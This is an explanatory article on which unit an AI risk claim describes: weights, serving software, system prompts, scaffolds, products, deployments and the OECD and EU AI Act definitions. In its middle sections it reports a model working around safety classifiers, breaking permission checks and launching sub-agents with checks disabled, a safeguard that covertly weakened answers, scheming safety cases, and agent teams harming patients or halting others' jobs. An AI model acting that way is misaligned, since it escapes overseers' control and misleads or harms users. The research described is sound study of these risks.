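# Units of analysis in AI risk assessment: model, system, product and deployment

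## What are the parts of a deployed AI, and which of them can be assessed?

The unit of assessment is the thing that a claim about AI danger or safety describes. It may be the file of numbers produced by training, the software built around that file, a named product that a company sells, one particular use of that product, or the company itself. People call all of these "AI", but they have different owners, and some stay fixed for years while others change overnight, so anyone reading a claim about risk needs to know roughly which of them contains which.

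In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions, and found that the line between "model" and "system" was often blurred. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture (the plan for the calculations that use them), and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Laws and standards draw the line in several other places, but this definition is close to how engineers use the terms.

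### From the weights outward

The core of an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that turns the text so far into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such a network as layers of simple connected units. A weight is the strength of one connection, and training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. DeepSeek's V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights, and uses 49 billion of them for any one token, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Stored at four bits each, the parameters would fill a file of about 800 gigabytes, which stays the same until someone trains the model further.

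Developers save many versions of a model's weights during training, and each frozen version is called a snapshot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes taking snapshots at various points in training and keeping a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. Changing the weights requires the file and suitable hardware, and takes anything from hours to months. Once a developer has published the file, anyone can alter a copy or compare two copies bit by bit. Otherwise, outsiders must rely on the version name, and companies treat names differently. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that each model identifier refers to one snapshot and that new weights get a new identifier. DeepSeek (2026), by contrast, launched an upgraded V4-Pro in August with the notice "Model names remain unchanged".

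Training itself has two stages. In pre-training the developer runs the network over a huge body of general data, which for a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting base model then goes through post-training. That stage includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb multiplies the active parameters by the training tokens and then by six. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

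6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

For the smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, pre-training compute comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both figures leave out post-training. These estimates matter because some laws attach duties to a model once its training compute passes a set number of FLOP. But compute is a loose guide to ability. When DeepSeek upgraded V4-Flash, the whole improvement came from post-training, with no change to the architecture or parameter count, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek Opens V4-Flash API Public Beta With Major AI Agent Upgrade*. The new version beat the earlier V4-Pro preview in multiple tests, although the preview had used nearly four times as much pre-training compute by the estimate above.

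A model's weights produce output only when serving software loads them onto chips, sends each user's request to a machine and picks the next token from the probabilities. Whoever runs the machines can change this layer within hours, and outsiders see only that the answers have become better or worse. InfoQ (2025) reported on three overlapping bugs in Anthropic's serving software that summer. One misrouted requests and, in the worst hour of August 31, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another, in a compiler, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic attributed the problems to infrastructure bugs alone. It warns in its documentation that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic may all change while the model identifier and weights stay the same.

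The system prompt is text containing instructions and background facts that the operator places before every conversation. The operator can change it in minutes with a text editor. For its own chat apps, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, and that version applies only in some chats with web search turned off. *System prompts* states that other chats use unpublished versions and that updates to the apps' prompt do not reach customers who use the programming interface.

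A scaffold is software that lets a model act over many steps. It sends the model a task, and the model may respond by requesting a tool, such as one that runs a program or opens a web page. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. In retrieval, software similarly looks up passages in a database or on the web and adds them to the input, so the model can answer from documents that were not in its training data. The company that wrote the scaffold can change it daily, and its customers may also control parts of it. For example, since October 2026, administrators at Anthropic's business customers have been able to switch off the tool that opens web pages or limit it to chosen sites, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

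A run of trouble with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gives an idea of how much these outer layers can do. In March and April 2026 users complained that the agent had become worse. Anthropic eventually found three causes, which it set out in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

- On March 4 it had lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works before it answers.
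- On March 26 it had shipped a change with a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had once sat idle for over an hour.
- On April 16 it had added a line to the system prompt asking for short replies, and one later test put the cost at 3% for two different models.

None of this affected the programming interface, so a customer calling the same models directly would have noticed nothing. Anthropic's own use and tests also did not reproduce the problems at first, and the company took over a week to identify the caching bug.

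Some safeguards are in the model's weights, because post-training has made the model likely to refuse certain requests, and changing them requires more training. Others are outside the weights, such as classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring of use, identity checks and account bans. The operator can replace these in a day or two. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that, in a narrow set of cases, would weaken the model's help with frontier AI development without telling the user. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company reversed this within 48 hours after a furious reaction. Users are now visibly switched to an older model instead, and Anthropic noted the replacement in the change log of its system card. Outsiders could object to the hidden safeguard only because Anthropic had announced it.

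A product is a system with a name, an interface, terms of use and default settings. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, content processing and web access. Several products can also share one set of weights, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 do. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and gives organisations and individuals it has vetted direct access to Mythos, with looser safeguards. A third product, a code scanner called Claude Security, also runs on Mythos. The seller can change a product's defaults or terms in a day, and customers see at least the name, the price and the terms they have to accept.

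Deployment means putting a model or system to use for particular people, with particular access and safeguards. The operator can widen or narrow that access as quickly as it can open and close accounts, and people without an account may never hear of the change. The company is the outermost part, and it includes the security, staff, safety policy and power to withdraw the product. These mostly change over months. Outsiders learn about them from what the company publishes, what leaks, and what a court or regulator makes it hand over.

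### One set of weights in four settings

DeepSeek deployed V4-Pro in all the usual settings at once. On April 24, 2026, DeepSeek (2026) released the weights for download, put the model in its chat app as "Expert Mode", and offered it through its application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text to the model and get text back. The company also said it was already using V4 for "in-house agentic coding".

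| | Downloaded file | API | Chat app | Agent for the developer's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the weights | Whoever downloads them | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| Who writes the system prompt and scaffold | The downloader | Mostly the customer | DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| Who can add safeguards outside the weights | The downloader | DeepSeek and the customer | DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| Can DeepSeek replace the weights later? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
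| What outsiders can inspect | The weights themselves | Answers to their own requests | Answers in the app | What DeepSeek chooses to publish |

People who download a model have the most freedom in how they use it, and the most work to do. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the technical report for another downloadable model, lists tasks for whoever deploys it. They should run safety tests in their own language and field, moderate inputs and outputs, confine the tools to a sandbox (a sealed-off part of the computer), and keep a person in charge of irreversible decisions. They should also log the model version and the quantization (the numerical precision of the stored weights). Nothing in the file enforces these steps, and no developer can recall copies that other people already have.

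API customers build most of the outer layers but never hold the weights. DeepSeek advertised that V4 works inside other developers' agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, so one company's weights may run in a rival's scaffold. API names are also a poor guide to which model is running, because the model behind an endpoint (the address to which customers send their requests) can change while the name stays the same. For three months after V4's launch, the older names "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner" both led to V4-Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning switched off and the other with it on.

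In the chat app, DeepSeek controls every layer, and the user chooses little more than the mode and the question. The staff agent is the hardest to assess from outside. It may work on the company's own code with permissions that no customer would get, and the public knows about it from a line in an announcement and a survey of 85 staff who used the model for coding. Anthropic has published more about its own internal use. In fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, it found that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started sub-agents with those checks disabled. Anthropic judged that the model did this to complete the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own.

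On launch day, the settings shared the same weights, and with them whatever knowledge, skills and tendency to refuse requests the model had learned in training. That changed when the V4-Flash upgrade went to the API first, while DeepSeek's website and mobile app stayed on the earlier version. Downloaded copies of the April weights also stayed the same.

### Capability, propensity, safeguards and exposure

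Capability is what an AI can do when someone tries hard to get it to. Testers usually measure it close to the weights. They take a snapshot of the model, add a scaffold and tools that bring out its best work, and remove safeguards so that refusals don't lower the score. Anthropic took a similar approach when it tested Mythos 5.1 for skill with biological and chemical weapons. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Outside testers may be unable to test this way. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) warns that isolating the core model is becoming impractical, because companies often do not disclose how their systems work and the components may be inseparable. It recommends testing the whole system with its built-in tools, though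 it acknowledges that unlimited tools would make the findings harder to interpret.

Propensity is what the AI tends to do, as *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) puts the contrast. The statistics differ as well. A standard capability model gives the chance of success on a task as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d)),

where θ is the AI's ability and d the difficulty of the task. The chance is one half when the two are equal, and more ability always helps. With a trait such as risk aversion, an assistant can have too much as well as too little. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore extends the S-shaped curve to propensities, and the battery scores answers against an interval with a lower and an upper bound. Researchers have had far less practice at this than at capability testing, and most existing indicators are simple averages of some bias or tendency.

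Testers usually measure propensity on a snapshot together with a system prompt. The prompt affects the score a good deal, so a score reported without it is hard to interpret. The battery's procedure uses system prompts to push a model along a scale from −3 to +3. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its consumer site, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

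Tests of safeguards measure how often they stop what they should, how often they block harmless requests, and how much effort it takes to get past them. Filters and account checks are tested in the system or product, since the weights contain neither. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's classifiers produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, and that it had found no evidence of a jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards) of critical severity. These findings about Fable may not apply to Mythos, which has the same weights but reaches customers through different safeguards.

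Exposure covers who and how many people can reach the AI, and what it can act on for them, including files, money, laboratory equipment and other people. It is a property of the deployment, and the best evidence is usage logs, which the operator holds. Outsiders mostly get totals, such as Bengio and colleagues' early 2026 estimate that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. For a downloaded model, even the developer lacks the logs. It may be able to count downloads, but it gets no record of who uses a copy on a private server or for what.

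## Why does the choice of unit change what a risk claim means?

Very different claims about the danger of one model can all be true if one is about the weights, another about the product and another about a year of actual use. This is easier to show with hypothetical numbers, because real ones rarely cover every unit at once.

### One model in three deployments

The figures in this example are hypothetical. Testers take a model, remove its safeguards and set it a harmful task, and it succeeds in 40% of attempts. The company then sells access to the model behind safeguards that block 95% of attempts. Users make 1,000 attempts a year, so the expected number of successes is

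1,000 × 0.40 × 0.05 = 20 a year.

If the company instead publishes the weights and nothing blocks the same 1,000 attempts, 400 succeed. If it keeps the model for its own staff, who work with better tools and no safeguards, 70% of attempts succeed, but the staff make only 10, so there are 7 successes.

| | Attempts a year | Success if not blocked | Share not blocked | Success per attempt | Successes a year |
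|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product with safeguards | 1,000 | 40% | 5% | 2% | 20 |
| Published weights | 1,000 | 40% | 100% | 40% | 400 |
| Staff only, better tools | 10 | 70% | 100% | 70% | 7 |

The figures of 40%, 2% and 20 a year are all correct, but they describe different units. The 40% is for the model with the testers' tools, the 2% is for the system with its safeguards, and the 20 a year is for one deployment with its particular users. The ranking also depends on the unit, since the staff version is the most dangerous per attempt but the least dangerous per year.

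The example assumes there would still be 1,000 attempts after the weights are published, which is a guess. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and fine-tuning the largest downloadable models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so the risk from misuse is concentrated among well-resourced groups. But the published weights would lead to fewer successes than the product only if attempts fell below 50 a year.

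"Blocks 95% of attempts" describes single attempts, and people can try again. If each try independently has a 5% chance of getting through, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring how much time people need to get round the safeguards. It counts a novice's whole project, lasting more than two weeks, as one "attempt". It then estimates the risk without the assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with a protected one, and compares the risk added by the protected assistant with the limit.

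### What carries over from one unit to another

A system's success at a task shows that its model can contribute to that task, though a search tool or a second model may have done the hard part. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) treat such a success as a lower bound on capability, meaning that the AI can do at least this much.

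A system's failure does not show that the model is incapable. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers have no principled way to know whether they have elicited a model's best performance, and that more training or a new scaffold may let it succeed later. In one older case, GPT-4 Turbo went from exploiting 5% of a set of software flaws to 71% at the first attempt with new scaffolding. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls the point a commonplace.

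Still, if testers make a serious effort to bring out a dangerous ability and fail, that is some evidence that attackers would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers who are better than any likely attacker could, in principle, rule out misuse, since only the abilities that attackers can bring out matter. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking before publishing the weights. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level in both fields, and this contributed to the decision to publish. The result applies to the weights, which are the right unit for an open-weight release, but someone with a better fine-tuning method could still overturn it.

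If well-equipped testers cannot get the weights to do something, a product with the same weights and weaker tools probably cannot do it either. This inference no longer holds once somebody adds better tools, so it matters exactly what the testers called "the model". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, that is, to work secretly against its developers. It reports that the argument did not describe the system it covered. "AI model" could have meant the language model alone, or also its scaffold, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. An agent with long-term memory may manage a scheme that the bare model could not, so the argument might hold for one and fail for the other.

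Safety in one deployment does not carry over to another. In the example above, publication raises the success rate per attempt from 2% to 40% with no change to the weights. Some real evidence comes from medicine, where the danger is error rather than misuse. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice radiology questions and found that deployment conditions, such as the evidence the model received, accounted for more of the variation in high-risk errors than model family did. One of those conditions supplied ideal evidence written by people who knew the right answers, which no hospital could reproduce.

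### Is safety a property of the model at all?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, a question about a model's safety is meaningful only if it specifies where and how people will use the model.

Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to get people to open a harmful link or attachment. They ran small tests and found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the text of such an email is ordinary, such as a request to open an attachment because a project has an urgent deadline. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, which would be unacceptable to legitimate users such as marketing departments. They make the same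 argument about biology, where most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work, and about disinformation, where an attacker can ask for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument applies less strongly to many other failures, such as accidents and bias. They also exempt the reproduction of memorised copyrighted text, and content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They first listed non-consensual intimate images as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader objected that the model cannot detect whether the person in the picture consented.

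Four recommendations follow. Defences against misuse should be mainly outside the model, where attackers use its output; for phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. Decisions about release should depend on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technology already allow. Red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do instead of asking whether a model can be misused, since any model can be. Outsiders should lead red teaming, because developers have a reason not to look for kinds of misuse they cannot prevent.

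Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He thinks some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the deployment, that deciding which takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out one or the other are unhelpful. The disagreement is about how many cases are exceptions, and it is smaller than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say outright that training models to refuse has its uses.

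The harmful part of a task is probably within the model's context more often now than in 2024. The phishing argument applies only when the dangerous part is outside that context, and an agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and sends both has the whole fraud in its context. Attackers can respond by splitting the job between models. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) notes that Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2025 that adversaries can combine individually safe models to carry out misuse that neither model manages reliably alone. When the missing fact is who is asking, the remedy may well have to come from outside the model's weights. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes checking users' credentials, such as the institution they work for, before releasing answers in fields like advanced virology.

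The biology example has held up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the real obstacles were materials and laboratory skill, though they accepted that AI might help with these. Anthropic has since judged that Mythos 5.1 could help with known weapons, which suggests that a model's ability now affects this risk, whatever system or setting the model is used in.

Email scanners still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but the developer's safeguards outside the model do not. The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) holds that enough fine-tuning can undo it in any model. People have already made thousands of downloadable text models with the safeguards disabled. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about refusals. It also supports O'Keefe, because in that case the most important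 things the developer still controls are what the weights can do and whether to publish them. Tse and colleagues accept that the deployment environment can change a model's risk without changing its capabilities, so they want stricter capability limits before an open release than before a closed one.

### Upstream and downstream safety

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call the traditional approach to the safety of cars and machinery "downstream". The engineer starts from a hazard in a particular place of use and works back to the faults that could cause it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home has to limit its force when it touches frail people who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the people at risk from the same robot are probably maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they start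 work. "Upstream" safety, which AI companies mostly practise, examines what a general model can do, largely apart from any application.

The car safety standard ISO 26262 similarly lets engineers analyse a part as a "safety element out of context", separately from any one vehicle. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult in practice, even for a flat electric motor. A car might have one motor per wheel, one on the rear axle plus one for each front wheel, or motors at the back only, and the analysis had to cover every arrangement. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

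The two traditions also have different standards for good performance. Safety engineers may aim for less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, while attackers in tests of language models sometimes get past the safeguards in tens of percent of attempts. McDermid and colleagues decline to call that rate unacceptable, because its acceptability depends on the use.

One proposal is to use the results of upstream tests in downstream analysis. If the tests show that a model does badly on data unlike its training data, for example, the engineers of a self-driving car would ask whether French and German road signs differ enough to cause an accident. The proposal's proponents admit that the method for doing this is still speculative. They would also keep some upstream work separate, since some dangers, such as the theft of a model's weights, could affect many industries at once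 and no single industry's regulator would be looking for them. Combining upstream and downstream work in this way is better than relying on either alone, though it depends on developers passing on what they find.

### From one agent to a team

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly leave aside misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues something that neither its developer nor its user wants. Their argument is weaker there because it depends on a person hiding the purpose of a request, and a model can deceive its user without such a person. Measuring the tendency towards misaligned behaviour in one agent may not be enough to assess a product, since a developer can then sell a product made of many agents. This is a problem even though the weights seem like the natural unit, given that training shapes the tendency.

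Srinivasan and colleagues gave the same programming jobs to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. They repeated this for five Claude models, with about 30 runs of each arrangement. One job was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both requirements and had to choose between them, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered at most 14 treatments.

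Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, 36 with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The models ranked differently on the other job, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest drop there, 3 points, while the other four models lost between 12 and 17. A good score for a single agent was therefore a poor guide to how a team would behave, and a small gap on one job did not guarantee a small gap on another.

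The main suspected cause is diffusion of responsibility. Coders in the sepsis teams were less likely to try out the finished program, notice that it missed patients and fix it. When the researchers controlled for these behaviours, the average gap between team and single agent shrank from 24 points to 4. On the recommender, the same behaviours explained only about 16% of the gap. The researchers observed the behaviours but did not assign them, so even the sepsis figure does not establish the cause. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to appoint one coder as safety lead and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

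The study also found that the unit that mattered more differed between applications, so nobody could have known in advance whether to study the model or the team of agents. In the sepsis runs, the choice of model explained 5% of the variation in safety scores, and adding the way the agents were organised raised this to 21%. For the recommender, the choice of model alone explained 24%, and organisation added only 6 points.

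The jobs were designed to force a trade-off, and the team's answer partly reflected obedience, since the client had asked for low costs and a coder who sticks to the assigned module is following instructions. All the models were Anthropic's. In an earlier study, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also tested two OpenAI models. They do not claim that every model has the gap. For Claude Opus 4.1, about 78% of the single agent's ethical advantage remained after they removed the cases in which the AI had refused the job.

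Agents that work for different people have related problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent, across 77 scenarios and models from three companies. It measured group performance, which is not quite the same as safety. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, against 64% for the single agent. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. The teams' disadvantage also varied with their instructions. In a simulated clinic, three extra instructions, including a rule to offer urgent patients only same-day appointments, raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% of a single agent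 working without those instructions.

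## What is an "AI system" to the OECD and the European Union?

The European Union took its legal definition of an AI system largely from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. OECD members agreed on a first version in 2019, as part of a set of AI principles, and revised it on November 8, 2023, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They chose to define "AI system" rather than "AI" because a system is more tangible and policymakers can act on it. The OECD's *What is AI?* acknowledges there is no clear line between AI and other software. For instance, software that turns pictures of text into text uses textbook AI methods, but the public no longer thinks of it as AI.

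The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, follows the revised wording closely but not exactly.

| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Same as 2023 |
| Inference | Nothing | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Same as 2023 |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Same as 2023 |
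| Surroundings | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Same as 2023 |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy" | Same as 2019 |
| Adaptiveness | Nothing | Systems also vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

The OECD gave a reason for each change. It dropped "human-defined" because a system can have an objective that nobody wrote down. Engineers can program a self-driving car to obey traffic rules without stating that the point is to protect lives, and ChatGPT acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text. The OECD added the phrase about inference to stress the role of input, which can be rules as well as data and can come from people or machines. It added "content" to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, although content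 is technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. It replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are real too. Adaptiveness covers systems that keep changing in use, such as voice recognition that adjusts to its user.

The OECD also reworded the part on autonomy because readers might have thought "varying levels" meant that a single system's autonomy goes up and down, but the EU kept the old phrase.

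The OECD's explanatory memorandum of March 2024 describes a model as "a core component of an AI system" (OECD, 2024). Developers typically build a system from one or more models, which they may develop by hand or automatically. To the OECD, a model can therefore be a set of rules written by an engineer, with no trained weights. The OECD also warns that if a system keeps learning after release, any assurance about its safety at launch may no longer hold once it has adapted. Assuring the safety of every future version, under all the data it might meet, is much harder than doing so for a fixed version. The OECD suggests building automated tests into the adaptation process, which would help to some extent.

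Other lawmakers have borrowed the OECD's definition. The US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 uses the 2019 wording almost unchanged, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights follows the 2023 version. California's 2025 law on frontier AI confusingly uses much the same words to define an "artificial intelligence model".

### The Commission's seven elements

The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements: a machine-based system, autonomy, adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs, and influence on an environment. The European Commission published the guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them on July 29 as C(2025) 5053. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

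Adaptiveness is optional, because under the article a system "may" exhibit it. A system needs the other six elements, though not all of them throughout its life. Most are easy to satisfy. "Machine-based" covers quantum computers and even biological systems that compute. Autonomy requires only some independence from people, and a program that needs someone to type in every input still qualifies if it produces the output by itself. Plenty of ordinary software does that and affects its surroundings, so distinguishing AI from other software depends almost entirely on inference, which the Commission calls indispensable.

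The Act uses "inference" more broadly than engineers, who normally mean running a trained model on new input. Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, includes both the process of obtaining outputs and the capability to derive models or algorithms from data. The Commission places the first mainly in the "use phase", after deployment, and the second mainly in the "building phase", before it. With a spam filter, people label emails as spam or not, and training derives a pattern from the labelled emails in the building phase. In the use phase, the filter applies that pattern to new mail. The filter can still be an AI system if it learns nothing after deployment, because it learned during the building phase.

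A system can also qualify as AI without learning from data. Recital 12 includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. The Commission gives the example of early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which programmers built from what doctors told them.

### Objectives and intended purpose

A system's objectives are internal to it, while its intended purpose is what the provider says it is for. In the Commission's example, the objective of a company's virtual assistant might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures. Its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks, which could mean restricting the documents it uses and the questions staff may ask.

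Article 3(12) ties a system's intended purpose to the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation, and the 2026 amendments left that wording unchanged (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The purpose helps to decide whether a system counts as "high-risk" and so has to meet stricter requirements. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a provider that presents a system as good for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, as intending those uses too. Excluding them in the terms of service would not help if the advertising promoted them. A provider could therefore move a system into or out of the high-risk class by rewriting its documents, without changing the system's weights or objectives.

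### What the Commission leaves out

The Commission puts several kinds of software outside the definition:

- Basic data processing follows fixed instructions that people wrote. Examples are a database query for last month's customers and a sales dashboard that shows totals and trends without recommending anything.
- Classical heuristics find approximate solutions with predefined rules. The example is a chess program that uses minimax, meaning that it looks ahead through possible moves and assumes the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for it.
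- Simple prediction includes forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.
- Some systems only improve or speed up established optimisation methods. The examples include machine learning that approximates cloud physics inside a weather simulation, and software that allocates a satellite's bandwidth.

The Commission's chess example is hard to reconcile with the OECD's view. In *What is AI?*, the OECD discusses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as a case of AI built from human-supplied knowledge. Deep Blue was essentially a very fast minimax program, and its good moves came largely from a "prodigious ability to reason about future trajectories in the game". The Commission excludes minimax, although it lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques a few pages earlier. Its position is therefore arguably inconsistent, and it disagrees with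 the OECD about Deep Blue despite using almost the same definition.

### Is logistic regression AI?

The exclusion of linear and logistic regression has caused the most trouble. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a number, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, for example that a borrower will default. A computer finds the numbers by fitting them to past cases. Lenders widely use logistic regression, and credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) noted early on that the exclusion could therefore have a large effect.

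In paragraph 42 the Commission excludes systems used to improve or accelerate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". It explains that these systems can infer but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'", and that long use may be a sign of this. Paragraph 49 also excludes any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, even if the system technically relies on machine learning.

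The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, objected the day after publication. It argued that recital 12 treats the capacity to infer as going beyond basic data processing, so any method that can infer must do more than basic data processing. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) also calls the reasoning about age "bizarre" and the appeal to performance an excuse. Technology's Legal Edge's *How many neurons must a system compute before you can call it* (2025) objects that the guidelines exclude simple statistical models but include neural networks that do nearly identical computations. Read literally, the performance test would also have the odd result of exempting an elaborate neural network that predicted no better than an average.

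*Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), written for the Commission by the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that many respondents wanted regression excluded from the definition because it is deterministic, has fixed parameters and does not learn after deployment. They feared needless burdens on familiar methods. (Industry bodies, AI providers and companies using AI made up 47% of respondents, and ordinary citizens under 6%.) But learning after deployment is optional under Article 3(1), and a neural network with frozen weights also has fixed parameters. Other respondents worried that developers would relabel AI as traditional software to escape the rules.

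ICCL reads paragraph 42 as excluding regression from the Act only where it helps some other calculation run better, so a regression model that makes decisions about people is still covered. This fits the paragraph's heading, "Systems for improving mathematical optimization", and its weather and satellite examples. It also leaves the Act's entry on credit scoring with something to regulate. It is probably the better reading, though the remark about long use does not fit it well.

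The drafting history doesn't settle the matter. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) recounts that the Commission's first draft listed AI techniques in an annex, including general statistical methods. Critics said this would cover a lot of conventional software. The Council, which represents the member states, replaced the annex with recitals that named logistic regression as machine learning, and the final Act dropped the list of methods.

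Poretschkin and Naeven then tested the boundary on two credit scorecards, tables that award points for things like income and late payments. They built both from the same 150,000 records. For the first, an algorithm divided each variable into bands and software selected the variables to use. For the second, people made those choices by hand, guided by statistics. Logistic regression produced the final weights in both. On data held back for testing, the two performed almost equally well. The automated card had an 85.2% chance of ranking a random borrower who paid above a random one who defaulted, compared with 85.0% for the handmade card.

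On their scale, which runs from 0 (people fix every rule) to 4 (deep neural networks), the automated scorecard is at level 3 and the handmade one at level 1. If paragraph 42 excludes regression as such, the handmade card may fall outside the Act while the very similar automated card falls inside. If fitting numbers to data counts as inference, both are AI systems. The model alone may not be enough to determine whether a system is covered, because the final regression step was the same kind of model in both cards and the difference came from how the data had been prepared for it.

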